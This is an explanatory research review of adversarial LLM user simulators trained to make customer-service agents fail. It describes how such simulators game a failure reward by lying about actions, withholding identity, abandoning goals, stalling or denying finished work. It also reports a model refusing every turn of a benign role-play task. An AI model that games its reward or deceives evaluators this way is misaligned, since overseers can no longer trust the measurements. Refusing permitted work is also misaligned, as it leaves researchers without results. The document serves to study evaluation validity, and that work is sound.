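# How adversarial user simulators game a reward for making agents fail

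## What is an adversarial user simulator, and when is a failure it causes invalid?

A user simulator is a program, usually a large language model, that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test or train an agent without hiring people to talk to it. The agent is another language model that answers the user and can call tools, which are functions that do things like look up an order or cancel a flight. The simulator has a goal and some facts that the agent must learn through conversation. An adversarial user simulator is one optimised, by training or by search, to lower the agent's success. Developers use them to find weaknesses that easy users don't expose, or to give an agent harder practice. But a simulated customer can also make a conversation fail by never stating what it wants, and that failure provides no information about the agent.

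### One conversation from start to finish

Much of the work in this area uses the format of *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Each task comes with a database, a set of tools, a written policy the agent must follow, and an instruction that only the simulator receives. The benchmark also stores the database changes that count as the right answer.

In one retail task, the simulator's instruction is to play Yusuf Rossi, zip code 19122, who has received an order of five items and wants to exchange two. He wants to swap the mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. He would like the keyboard to be full-size with RGB backlighting, but will accept one without a backlight if that isn't available. He is detail-oriented and wants everything handled at once.

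The simulated Rossi opens with the order number and mentions "a couple of exchanges". The agent, running on GPT-4o, asks for his email address. Rossi declines and gives his name and zip code instead, which the policy also accepts, and the agent's first tool call uses these to find his customer ID. When the agent asks which items he wants to exchange, he describes only the keyboard. The agent looks up the order and the store's keyboards, and reports two full-size clicky models in stock, one with no backlight at $269.16 and one with a white backlight at $244.91. Rossi picks the first and confirms. The agent calls the exchange tool for only the keyboard, and the order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

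Rossi brings up the thermostat only after this. The agent finds a compatible model, gets a second confirmation and calls the exchange tool again. This time the tool returns an error, because it accepts only delivered orders. The agent transfers the case to a human.

A verifier, the program or judge that decides whether a task succeeded, now scores the result. In τ-bench, it compares the final database with the one the right answer would have produced. If the user needed particular information, it also checks that the agent's messages contain it. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The right answer here was a single exchange covering both items. The final database shows an exchange of only the keyboard, so the agent scores 0.

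Yao and colleagues class this as the agent's mistake, and the policy supports that. The exchange tool can be used only once per order, and the agent must first remind the customer to confirm that the list of items is complete. Rossi made the task harder by raising his items one at a time, but the agent would have avoided the failure by asking him whether the list was complete.

Other failures come from the user's instruction or the simulator rather than the agent. The benchmark's builders read the 40 failed conversations from one run of the 115 retail tasks and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the user's instruction. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the successor benchmark, reports a 40% error rate for the original retail simulator, with critical errors at 12%, even though that simulator was not rewarded for making agents fail.

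Because both models choose their words partly at random, the agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The solve rate is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. Researchers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k do. If a task has a solve rate of 0.5 and attempts are independent, pass@4 is about 0.94 and pass^4 is about 0.06. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

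### Why builders want harder users

Ordinary simulated users are too easy for agents to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who played the customer across 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators gave complete information early, seldom showed real uncertainty, and quietly adjusted after an agent's mistake where people would have objected. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with the people.

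Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, attribute part of this to developers training language models to be helpful assistants. When told to play a patient, such a model volunteers symptoms that the doctor should have to ask about. An agent that practises on these simulated patients has little reason to learn to ask.

There are three ways to make a simulated user more difficult. The simplest is to write the difficult behaviour by hand. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, scripted users who request unavailable services, go off topic, lose patience or send half-finished messages. Their simulator still gives the agent all the information it needs. One module tracks which facts the user has conveyed and, if the user tries to leave early, makes sure the user conveys the rest first.

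The second way is prompt search, used in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026). A language model rewrites the simulator's instructions over several rounds, and an optimiser keeps the versions that lower the agent's performance most. The third is alternating reinforcement learning, used in *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where the agent and the user take turns training while the other stays fixed. Prompt search and reinforcement learning risk producing invalid behaviour because they change the user in whatever direction earns more reward, whereas a hand-written user stays as difficult as its author made it.

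Harder users are easier to justify in testing than in training. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced random sentences in a cooperative simulator's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. They trained some agents on these masked users and others on clear ones. With a four-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, the agents trained with a fixed share of masked sentences did worse in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 7.2 points on average. On a second benchmark, ToolWOZ, masked users became useful only after Bao and colleagues changed the training method to assign credit to individual turns. These results show that training on harder users can fail to produce a better agent, but they don't settle what an optimised adversary would do, because the masked users lost information at random and had no reward for causing failure.

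### The failure reward and GRPO

Let S be 1 if the verifier passes a conversation and 0 if it does not. The simplest failure reward gives the simulator 1 − S, which averages to one minus the agent's solve rate over many conversations. Real systems usually add a term to restrain the simulated user. Liu and colleagues add a judge's score for rational behaviour, and Sharma and colleagues add a penalty for invalid conversations.

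A common way to train a language model on such a reward is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting far from a reference model.

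In an invented example, the agent completes the Rossi task in one of four conversations. The agent's rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Under the failure reward, the simulator's rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1.

| What happens in the conversation | Agent's reward | Agent's advantage | Simulator's reward | Simulator's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi names both items at the start | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |
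| Rossi would name the thermostat if asked, but the agent does not ask | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Rossi insists when asked that the keyboard is the only item, then requests the thermostat after the exchange | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Rossi never gives an email address, or a name and zip code | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |

The simulator's advantage is +0.58 in all three conversations, even though a better agent would have succeeded only in the one where the agent forgot to ask. The false answer and the missing identification made success impossible for any agent in the other two.

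If every attempt in a GRPO group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Basic GRPO also applies one advantage to a whole conversation, so, as Bao and colleagues point out, a turn that asks for a missing date gets the same credit as a turn that repeats a failed search.

The agent can also exploit the simulated user. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against a simulator with little randomness in its replies. The training reward kept rising, but the agent's success with a different simulated user peaked and then fell.

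### Valid difficulty and invalid failure

Difficulty is valid when the simulated user still pursues its assigned goal and a competent agent could overcome the difficulty. A failure is invalid when the simulated user's behavior caused it and no agent could have avoided it. In set-ups where the simulated user also judges the outcome, a failure is also invalid when that verdict is false.

A user who reveals an order number only after several questions is hard to serve, but an agent that keeps asking will eventually get it. A user who never reveals it makes success impossible if the agent has no other way to find the order. In τ-bench's retail shop, the agent can also find orders through the customer's profile, as it does in another of the published conversations, where a customer called Mei Kovacs cannot remember her order number. But the agent cannot help a user who withholds their identity,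 because the policy forbids it to help anyone it has not authenticated. Whether withholding information makes a task impossible or only harder therefore depends on the agent's tools and the policy.

In the same conversation, the simulated Kovacs first gives an email address that is not in the database, then supplies her name and zip code when the lookup fails. Real customers make recoverable errors like this. If the simulator had kept repeating the wrong address and offered nothing else, no agent could have completed the task, and the failure would have been invalid.

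A simulated user can also make a failure invalid without refusing anything, by stalling for too long. τ-bench stops a conversation after 30 agent actions, so the agent can't use any fact the user holds back until then.

A polite user can also cause an invalid failure by abandoning the assigned goal. If the simulated Rossi had chosen the white-backlit keyboard, which was in stock and $24 cheaper, the agent would have done as he asked and the verifier would have failed it, because the hidden instruction called for no backlight. If he had instead hesitated over both keyboards, asked about prices and finally chosen the right one, he would have taken up more of the agent's time but left the task intact.

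Whether a request that the agent cannot fulfil makes a valid test depends on what the verifier rewards. Shim and colleagues add such requests to the user's original goal, for example a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no option for seats. The agent has to decline or ignore the request and book the train anyway, and the verifier compares the database with the outcome of the original goal. This test is valid because the agent can refuse the request and still pass. If the verifier required the window seat, or if the simulated user withheld all other information until it got one, the test would be invalid because every agent would fail.

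A verifier can also pass an agent that should fail. Shim and colleagues left out eight τ-bench tasks whose correct solution is a transfer to a human, because agents facing difficult users transferred too often. An agent could have passed those tasks by giving up.

One symptom of invalid difficulty is that it affects good and bad agents alike. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports an example, measured on user frustration instead of task success. Some simulated users were trained with a frustrated ending fixed in advance. They ended about 75 to 78% of conversations frustrated with each of four agents, roughly six times the human rate. Other users only started with little patience. They became frustrated in 38.6% of conversations with a dry, verbose agent and 9.8% with a more understanding one, so only their results helped evaluators tell the agents apart. A uniform result is only a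 warning sign, though, because four weak agents could all fail a fair test.

The definition of an invalid failure refers to every possible agent, and nobody can test them all. Researchers instead use a validity check, which is a rule, a judge or a human reviewer for deciding whether the simulated user behaved acceptably. Sharma and colleagues accept a conversation only if the user conveys all the information the task requires, stays focused on the assigned goal, remains willing to make progress, and behaves naturally and consistently without excessive repetition.

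Ordinary simulators already struggle to meet standards of this kind. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tested simulators on tasks with seven pieces of information to convey. The best simulator produced valid conversations 12.6% of the time, and every earlier simulator did so less than 1% of the time. The validity check also covered naturalness, so a conversation could fail it even if the agent had a fair chance of completing the task.

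## What do simulated users do to force a failure?

A simulated user has four powers, and it can use any of them to produce a failure that no agent could have avoided. It chooses what to ask for, holds information that the agent can't get anywhere else, and influences how the conversation runs and when it ends. In some set-ups, it also decides whether the agent succeeded.

Like simulated users, real customers ask for services that don't exist, forget details, lose their tempers and complain about good work. A validity check therefore has to test whether the agent could still have completed the task, rather than ban all difficult behaviour.

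Most of the examples below come from simulators that received no reward for making agents fail. They show how a simulator can cause an invalid failure, but not that simulators optimised for such a reward have done so.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the errors of one such simulator, which tests voice agents by calling an airline, a healthcare HR department and an IT help desk. Before a call is scored, a judge model checks it for five types of error by the simulated caller, and the system reruns any call that contains one. The judge flagged 714 calls across four voice agents.

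| Caller's error | How it spoils the result | Share of flagged calls |
|---|---|---|
| Premature ending | The caller hangs up before the agent can make the required change | 63.9% |
| Decision-tree violation | The caller accepts or rejects an option against its instructions, so the agent makes the wrong change | 52.9% |
| Missing information | The caller doesn't provide a fact that the agent asked for and needed | 28.6% |
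| Extra modification | The caller requests something outside its goal, and the agent does it | 1.3% |
| Duplicate modification | The caller repeats a request that the agent has already fulfilled, and the agent makes the change again | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 42.4% of the flagged calls contained at least two errors. Like τ-bench, EVA-Bench compares the final database with the correct one. It compares their hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, so any missing, wrong or extra change gives the agent a score of 0, even if the caller caused it.

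### Power over the goal

A simulated user can ask for the wrong thing. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, read about 50 conversations in which small open-weight models played the user. Confusion about the goal made up 33% of the errors they found. In one example, the simulator is told to return one item and exchange another, but it asks to return both.

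An agent that obeys will process two returns. The correct database contains one return and one exchange, so the comparison fails. A judge that read only the conversation would pass the agent, because the customer got what they asked for.

EVA-Bench's callers can cause the same problem when they make choices during a call. A caller might have instructions to accept an earlier flight only if it costs less than $200 extra. If the caller accepts one that costs $250 extra, the agent books it and the final database is wrong.

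A simulated user can make an agent fail by changing its request, as a real customer might. The agent should then follow the new request, but the benchmark's correct answer is still based on the original one, so an agent that serves the customer well fails the test.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (*MIMESIS*, 2026) looked for difficult behaviour in 2,155 conversations between AI assistants and people who also reported their private thoughts about each exchange. A language model labelled this behaviour and sorted it into 13 categories. In 94 instances, people added or tightened requirements after the assistant had made progress. Phan and colleagues don't assume that these people meant to be obstructive, since a new requirement may reflect a real change in what someone needs.

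Another category covers people who add restrictions that rule out the assistant's proposed solution. A simulator could use this to make its own goal unreachable. Suppose the correct database contains a booking for the only flight within the customer's budget, which leaves in the morning. If the simulated customer rejects that flight and insists on flying after noon, the agent can only book nothing or book a flight that is too expensive. The agent fails either way, because its database won't match the correct one.

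A simulated user can also demand something the agent's tools can't provide, because no suitable tool exists or because a tool lacks the necessary option. Shim and colleagues call this "unavailable service", the first of the four behaviours they built. To create these demands, GPT-4.1-mini reads the user's original goal and writes three extra requests, such as a train with wheelchair access or a guesthouse that takes pets. The simulator then receives the original goal and an instruction to include the extra requests if the agent can fulfil them.

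That condition keeps the test valid because the simulated user can drop the extra wishes when the agent declines them. Without it, the user might keep demanding the impossible. Mehri and colleagues found that 11% of errors involved overemphasizing one part of the goal, and some of these simulators never moved past a part that was unachievable. The agent correctly refuses, the user asks again, and the conversation reaches its limit before they discuss the parts the agent could have done. The database comparison then fails because those parts are missing. A judge that scored customer satisfaction would also fail the agent.

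Real people also persist after a refusal. Shim and colleagues cite marketing research on entitled customers, who expect staff to meet any demand. Many such customers would eventually accept the refusal or go elsewhere, but a simulator rewarded for making the agent fail has no reason to do either.

### Power over information

Phan and colleagues describe a simulated customer who withheld the one piece of information the agent needed. In this τ-bench retail task, the customer, Aarav Anderson, wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available. His instructions describe him as a private person who is reluctant to share information unless it's absolutely necessary.

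A human who played Anderson asked why the agent needed his name and zip code, then gave them and went on with the exchange. In the same role, Phan and colleagues' own simulator, the nine-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS, offered the order number but refused to identify itself over several turns and finally asked for a transfer. No agent could have completed the exchange, because the shop requires authentication, but a database comparison would record this as the agent's failure.

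Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS to resemble real users, with no reward for making agents fail. One part of its training did reward difficult behaviour, using scores for how clearly the simulator expressed an assigned behaviour (e), how well it timed it (p), how natural it sounded (n) and how consistent it stayed with the task (c):

reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

If each score runs from 0 to 1, a conversation with full marks for the first three and zero for consistency still earns 0.9. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation can earn a high reward while breaking task constraints. This reward probably didn't directly teach MIMESIS to refuse identification, because the conversations in that part of the training began after the identity check. Phan and colleagues present the refusal as an example of a simulator exaggerating a trait in its instructions.

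Shim and colleagues' second behaviour, "incomplete utterances", makes information harder to get without removing it. They built it in two ways. In one, a language model rewrites an ordinary message as a fragment, imitating five examples drawn at random from real chat logs. A request to reserve a train for two people becomes "Book train, 2". In the other, the program cuts a message off at a random point, as if the user had pressed "send" too early.

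The cut could easily make the task impossible, because a simulator that treated the lost words as sent might never give the agent the missing date or address. To prevent this, the module that tracks conveyed facts marks the lost information as unsent, and the simulator has to provide it later. Shim and colleagues also rerun any conversation in which the user failed to convey the whole goal.

Simulators also invent information. In 23% of the errors that Mehri and colleagues found, the simulator contradicted its instructions or the background facts. In one example, a simulated traveller is told that he doesn't have his credit card details with him, but makes some up when the agent needs them for a booking. If the agent accepts the invented card, the booking may fail or leave the wrong payment in the database. Real people misremember card numbers too, so the difficulty is valid if the agent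 can catch the error by checking the number against the cards on the customer's account. But if the agent has only the customer's word, it can't tell an invented number from a real one.

The agent depends even more on what the customer says when the customer controls a device. In the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, the simulated customer has tools for checking and changing a phone's settings, and the agent has to guide the customer through the repair. Suppose the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, and the simulator replies that it has done so but never calls the tool. The agent then looks for other causes, and the phone still has no connection at the end. A verifier that inspects the phone will fail the agent.

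A simulated user can force a failure by lying about both what it has done and what it sees. If a help-desk caller wrongly says they have restarted the router, a good agent would ask them to read out what the screen shows. An honest but careless caller would then notice the mistake, but a simulator that also lies about the screen leaves the agent with no way to find the fault.

### Power over the course of the conversation

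A simulated user can provide every necessary fact and still prevent the agent from finishing. Sharma and colleagues, who optimised their simulator against agents, tell their validity judge to penalise "revealing goal slots while avoiding realistic progress". A slot is a piece of information that the task requires, such as an order number. A simulated customer could give all of them, then answer each request for confirmation with another question. Many policies forbid the agent to change an order without a clear yes, so the conversation would continue until it reached the limit. A check that only counted the facts provided would accept this user. The instruction shows that Sharma and colleagues anticipated this behaviour, but not how often it occurred. The same instructions allow a user to be frustrated, cautious or confused.

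Simulated users can also use up the conversation by digressing. In Shim and colleagues' "tangential" behaviour, the user brings up topics unrelated to the task. The program picks a random persona, and a language model writes a question, opinion or piece of personal news to suit it. The program then merges this with the user's planned message, so the task can still move forward. Another model checks whether the agent responded to the digression. If the agent didn't, the user complains, sometimes in place of the next useful message. Shim and colleagues modelled this behaviour on customers who want rapport or constant attention.

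An agent can usually answer a digression briefly and return to the booking within the 30-step limit. If every message were a digression or gibberish, the agent would run out of steps because the user would never get to the task. An occasional garbled message is normal, though. One of the real fragments that Shim and colleagues collected is "adam ol".

Their fourth behaviour is "impatience". The simulated user may become angry when the agent admits it has failed, or when the user has provided everything and the task is still unfinished. Each such event makes anger more likely. The program chooses at random between insults, threats (such as legal action or bad publicity) and demands to hurry up. After the first outburst, the user stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.

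An angry user can lead an agent to give up. In a preliminary experiment, Shim and colleagues ran 60 τ-bench tasks four times each. GPT-4.1-mini transferred the customer to a human 17 times when users were cooperative and 87 times when they were impatient. If the task required a database change, a transfer left it undone and the verifier recorded a failure. The agent could have avoided these failures, since the users had provided what it needed. An abusive user becomes invalid when they insult the agent instead of giving it information. One of Phan and colleagues' 13 categories is close to this and covers people who express urgency or dissatisfaction but don't explain what the assistant should correct.

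A simulated caller can make an agent fail by repeating a request that the agent has already fulfilled. Bogavelli and colleagues report that this occasionally happens when the caller gets into a loop. The agent makes the change a second time, so the database's fingerprint no longer matches the correct one and the agent scores 0. This happened mainly with models other than their usual simulator, which explains why the error appears in the catalogue but not in any of the 714 flagged calls.

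EVA-Bench reruns such calls, but not all of them would count as invalid failures under the definition used here. A real caller who isn't sure whether a request went through may repeat it, and a careful agent would check the record and explain that it has already made the change. Checking the record wouldn't help if the repeated request sounds like a new one. For example, a caller who asks again to add a bag to a booking might want a second bag.

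Early exits are much more common. Wrongful termination, a category that also includes users who never end the conversation, accounted for 21% of the errors in Mehri and colleagues' sample. In an example from Shim and colleagues, an agent has found a flight from Dallas to Newark and asks the simulated customer to confirm the details. The customer confirms and ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never gets a turn to book the flight. The database stays unchanged and the agent fails.

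A real person who typed "yes" and closed the window would often still get the ticket, because the agent could keep working. In the simulation, the agent stops when the user leaves. Shim and colleagues therefore added a module that removes the user's end-of-conversation marker if the agent still has something to do. But a user may have good reasons to leave. EVA-Bench lets its callers hang up after at least five turns in a row without progress from the agent.

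In the most extreme case, the simulator refuses to take part. Phan and colleagues tested agents in PersuadeGym, an environment where the agent tries to change a simulated user's opinion. After each argument, the user has to reply and state its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The agent's reward depends on how far that position moves.

When Claude Opus 5 played the user, it refused on all 672 turns and produced no text. For each refusal, the environment inserted a stock sentence about having trouble understanding the argument, left the user's position unchanged, and gave the agent a reward of zero. All five versions of the agent scored 0.00, whereas they scored between 45 and 69 with GPT-5.6 as the user.

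Phan and colleagues confirmed the cause by resending five of the requests separately, and Claude Opus 5 refused every time. Claude Sonnet 5 answered normally when given the input from one of the refused turns, moving from "neutral" to "partly agree". They therefore treat the zeros as simulator failures. A researcher would likewise have discarded the session if a human participant had declined to take part.

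Claude Opus 5 was not rewarded for lowering the agents' scores. If its reward had been one minus the agent's score, each of these refusals would have earned it the maximum. Because of how the environment handles errors, training on that reward would have taught it to stop playing the user.

### Power over the verdict

PersuadeGym also gives the simulated user direct control over the score, because the user reports its own change of opinion. A simulator rewarded when the agent fails could discuss every argument politely and report the same position each time, which would count as a failure to persuade. A person who was honestly unconvinced would give the same answers, so the transcript alone might not reveal that the simulator was gaming its reward.

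A user who rates the agent's work can also apply a standard they never mentioned. This was the most common behaviour in the human conversations that Phan and colleagues studied, with 285 instances. Someone might ask for a summary and then dislike it because they had wanted bullet points. An agent can often prevent this by asking about preferences first, but not if the simulator invents the standard after seeing the work.

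The simplest way for a simulated user to force a failure is to deny what the agent did. Suppose an agent correctly exchanges a keyboard, but the simulated customer insists that nothing has happened. If the customer's rating decides the result, the agent fails. A language model judging the conversation might also fail the agent, particularly if it can't see the tool calls. A database comparison would still pass the agent, as long as the agent made no further changes.

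The denial can still cause a real failure if the agent believes it. The agent might repeat the exchange, cancel it or issue a refund, and the database would no longer match the correct one. The denial is a valid difficulty when success is judged by comparing the databases, because a competent agent could look up the order and explain that the exchange had gone through. But even that agent would fail if the customer decided the result.

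Marketing researchers have studied real customers who complain without good reason. Shim and colleagues drew on this work but merged these customers into their "unavailable service" category, so their simulated users make impossible requests but aren't designed to deny that the agent finished a task. Neither Mehri and colleagues nor Bogavelli and colleagues list false denials among their simulators' errors. Neither study rewarded its simulators for making the agent fail, so they had nothing to gain from a false denial.

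## Why does rewarding failure favour invalid users?

A simulator that is rewarded when the agent fails earns the highest possible score by abandoning its goal or hanging up early. Without that reward, it may still do these things by accident, but it gains nothing from them.

The simplest failure reward, one minus the agent's score, can't average more than 1. A user who makes the task impossible always averages 1, because every agent fails every time. A fair user averages 1 only if the current agent also fails every time, so it can match but never exceed the reward of a user who makes the task impossible.

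A fair user and an impossible user earn the same reward when the agent fails, but if the agent is training too, their rewards diverge. A fair user leaves the agent some way to succeed, so the user's reward drops once the agent finds it. The impossible user still earns 1, whatever the agent learns. Impossible behaviour is also easier to find, because a user who refuses to identify themselves defeats every agent that must check identity, while a fair user has to expose a weakness in one particular agent.

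This argument is older than language-model user simulators. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) made it about an adversary that builds mazes for another agent to navigate. If the adversary's reward rises as the agent's falls, the adversary has an incentive to put the goal where the agent can't reach it. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) applied the same reasoning to an adversary that builds websites, in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*. The argument depends only on the reward, so it also applies to simulated users. It doesn't show how quickly or to what extent a simulator would become invalid.

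### The drift penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep a model close to its starting policy, meaning the probabilities with which it originally chose what to say. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one, training then aims to maximise:

average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the conversations that the trained simulator produces. It is zero if the simulator hasn't changed, and it grows as the simulator produces more behaviour that was originally rare. The weight λ sets how strongly that change is penalised.

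At the optimum, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another can't improve the total. This means that reward − λ log(π/π₀) must be the same for every behaviour. Rearranging gives the result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves in full:

optimal probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / λ)

Suppose the simulator can behave in only two ways. As a fair but hard user, it leaves the agent with 40% success and earns 0.6. As an impossible user, it earns 1.0. The starting policy is impossible 1% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the ratio of impossible to fair conversations becomes:

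(0.01 / 0.99) × exp(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.55

The impossible user's share is then 0.55 / 1.55, or about 36%. Other values of λ and other agents give the following shares.

| Agent's success against the fair user | Difference in reward | Invalid share at λ = 0.2 | Invalid share at λ = 0.1 | Invalid share at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 7% | 36% | 97% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 36% | 97% | over 99.9% |

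Halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the share from 36% to 97%. If λ stays at 0.1 and the agent's success rate rises from 40% to 80%, the share also rises to 97%. The incentive to simulate an impossible user therefore grows as the agent improves, because the improvement reduces only the fair user's reward.

This can make a better agent look worse. At λ = 0.1, the weaker agent passes about 26% of its conversations with the trained simulator. The stronger agent does twice as well as the weaker one with fair users, but it passes less than 3% of its conversations with the simulator once the simulator has trained against it.

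A real simulator has more than two options, and it might find a harder fair user instead. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of playing a fair user with whom the agent succeeds 10% of the time. That user gets a reward of 0.9, only 0.1 less than the impossible user. At λ = 0.1, the trained simulator would still play the impossible user about 2.7 times as often as this fair one, although both started at 1%. A reward that peaks at moderate difficulty would change this ranking.

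The penalty works much better against gibberish than against an uncooperative user. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-billion chance of talking gibberish throughout a conversation, and that this always makes the agent fail. At λ = 0.05, the share of gibberish in the 40% example stays below one in 100,000, while behaviour that started at 1% becomes dominant. A simulated user can refuse to confirm an order or leave early using ordinary sentences, which the starting model already produces. The penalty therefore steers the simulator towards invalid behaviour that looks like normal conversation.

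A similar problem arises with another kind of adversary. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both set tasks and solve them, and rewarded the task-setter when the solver scored badly. They call the drift penalty pivotal because it stops the task-setter from producing meaningless text. Some runs still degenerated eventually, and they added a score for quality.

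*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with this penalty, the optimal policy keeps some probability on every action the starting policy could take. That guarantee would hold even in the 97% case above, where only 3% of conversations have fair users.

The values of λ in the example are realistic. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested weights from 0.05 to 1 when training language models on mathematics. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the formula describes an ideal optimum. The same paper shows that the usual version of GRPO estimates the penalty in a way that biases its updates, so it doesn't optimise this objective exactly. Without any penalty, maximising reward collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022)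 points out.

### Which user errors make agents fail?

In the example, invalid behaviour always defeats the agent, but in practice some errors by the simulated user do far more damage than others. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) compared these errors using simulators that had no reward for making agents fail.

Seven language models each simulated the user against the same agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. The tasks covered telecom, retail, banking and airline services, and each simulator attempted each task once. With only the simulator changing, the agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

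To judge the users, Claude Opus 4.8 turned each task's private instructions into about six criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Opus then graded 2,618 conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them. Two of the four types of error contrast sharply. In premature disclosure, the user gives information before the agent asks for it. In goal deviation, the user stops too early, accepts an outcome that its instructions rule out, or gives up on the goal.

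For each simulator in each domain, Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's pass rate in conversations with and without each type of error. They used only comparisons with at least five conversations with the error and five without it. Goal deviation lowered the pass rate by 0.515 on average, but it was rare, with 134 cases. Premature disclosure was the most common error, with 480 cases, but lowered the pass rate by only 0.043. Its effect was also inconsistent, and in the median comparison the agent did slightly better when the error was present.

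These differences suggest that a simulator rewarded for failure would earn about half a point more in conversations where it deviates from its goal, so GRPO would make goal deviation more common. Premature disclosure would earn almost nothing extra. If the errors caused all of the measured differences, the formula at λ = 0.1 would raise goal deviation from about 5% of conversations to about 90%, and premature disclosure from about 18% to 26%.

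But the errors may not have caused the whole difference. A long or confusing task could lead both the user to lose track of its goal and the agent to fail. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations within the same domain but had only one attempt per task, so they couldn't separate the effect of the user's errors from the effect of the task. The agent's failure may also come before the user's error. A user can accept an inadequate outcome only if the agent has offered one, and a user might give up because the agent is making no progress.

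The grading adds some uncertainty. Opus both wrote and applied the criteria, and one author checked only a small sample. Tool records showed that the user had skipped a required action in 54 of 658 telecom conversations, yet 23 of those 54 passed every criterion.

A simulator optimised to make agents fail might also behave differently from one that errs by accident. It could learn to deviate at the most damaging moment, or find a tactic that these seven simulators never used, such as denying that finished work was done. Jain and Sandhu didn't train any simulators, so their results show which errors are associated with failure, but not which ones a simulator would learn if it were rewarded for failure.

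*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a search for difficult users. A language model repeatedly rewrote the user's persona, and the researchers kept versions that lowered the agent's success. They rejected a persona if judges found serious user errors in more than 5% of the failed conversations. On unseen telecom tasks, the resulting persona lowered GPT-5.4's success by 25.3 percentage points. Without this check during the search, the reduction was only 10.5 points.

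Removing a restriction should have made it easier to find harmful personas. However, Xie and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted search may have drifted towards invalid behaviour, which would have added little to the final scores because they left out invalid conversations. They also suggest that the search may have found tricks that worked only on particular tasks.

### What slows the drift?

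Short searches leave little time for the simulator to drift. Sharma and colleagues ran their prompt search for four rounds and 20 conversations per task. If 1% of conversations were invalid at random, 20 conversations would have only an 18% chance of including at least one. But the model that rewrites the instructions can suggest a refusal without having seen one, so prompt search doesn't depend entirely on chance.

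In reinforcement learning, rare behaviour needs time to become common. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly over time under idealised training, so behaviour that starts at 1% takes a long time to reach 50%. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a strong drift penalty, but a longer run removes that protection. Once every conversation in a GRPO group is impossible, all the rewards are equal and the failure reward provides no signal to reverse the change.

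A fixed goal rules out some forms of invalid behaviour. Sharma and colleagues keep the user's goal separate from the instructions their search can change. Xie and colleagues search only over the persona, and they reject any persona that refers to a particular task or conflicts with its goal. Neither search can change the goal, but a persona could still tell the user to avoid confirming anything. A fixed goal constrains reinforcement learning less, because training changes the model itself and the simulator can learn to ignore a goal that is still in its instructions.

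Limits on an adversary's power have also mattered outside conversation. In another experiment by Dennis and colleagues, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers gradually raised the adversary's strength until it matched the robot's. The adversary could then make the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training.

The starting model's cooperative habits also slow the drift, because they make deliberate obstruction rare at first. But cooperative models still make mistakes, and a failure reward can reinforce them. Xie and colleagues checked 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a benchmark whose simulated users have traits such as impatience and confusion. In 28% of them, the simulated user made an error serious enough to compromise the task. In the 40% example at λ = 0.1, a simulator that started with this error rate would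 be invalid more than 95% of the time if every such error guaranteed failure. Many probably don't, so the true figure would be lower.

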